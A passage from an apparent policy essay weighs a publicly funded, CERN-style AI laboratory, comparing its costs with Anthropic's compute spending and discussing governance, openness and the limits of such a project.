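The idea of a public alternative predates ChatGPT. In 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an AI laboratory modelled on CERN. Hassabis has also said he would like something like a CERN for AGI, alongside an inspection body like the one that monitors nuclear power.

CERN's rules would suit many of the people who want DeepMind separated. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. Its founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, and in 1993 the laboratory put the Web's software into the public domain, producing a spillover that few corporate labs have exceeded.

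Governments would have to spend much more on AI than they do on CERN, whose yearly budget would buy roughly two weeks of Anthropic's compute. A 2025 plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of the first three years at €30 billion to €35 billion, which would pay for about a year of Anthropic's compute at the latest rate. The European Commission began on a smaller scale in November 2025 with RAISE, a €107 million pilot to give scientists access to computing, data and expertise in AI. Anthropic spends a little less than that on compute in a day.

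Such a laboratory could not realistically buy DeepMind. It would have to hire researchers one at a time, on public salaries, and might attract mostly those who object to military work or want to publish. In 2023 Lewis Ho of DeepMind and several co-authors considered a narrower version, an international AI safety project. They warned that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, and that those companies might be reluctant to give the project access to their models.

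CERN's members can share their results easily because a discovery like the Higgs boson has no commercial or military use. But governments that had paid for a model that finds flaws in other countries' software would be tempted to keep it secret. A public laboratory would be most likely to stay open if it worked on safety, medicine and basic science and did not build the strongest general models, but it would then have no control over how Google and its rivals build them.
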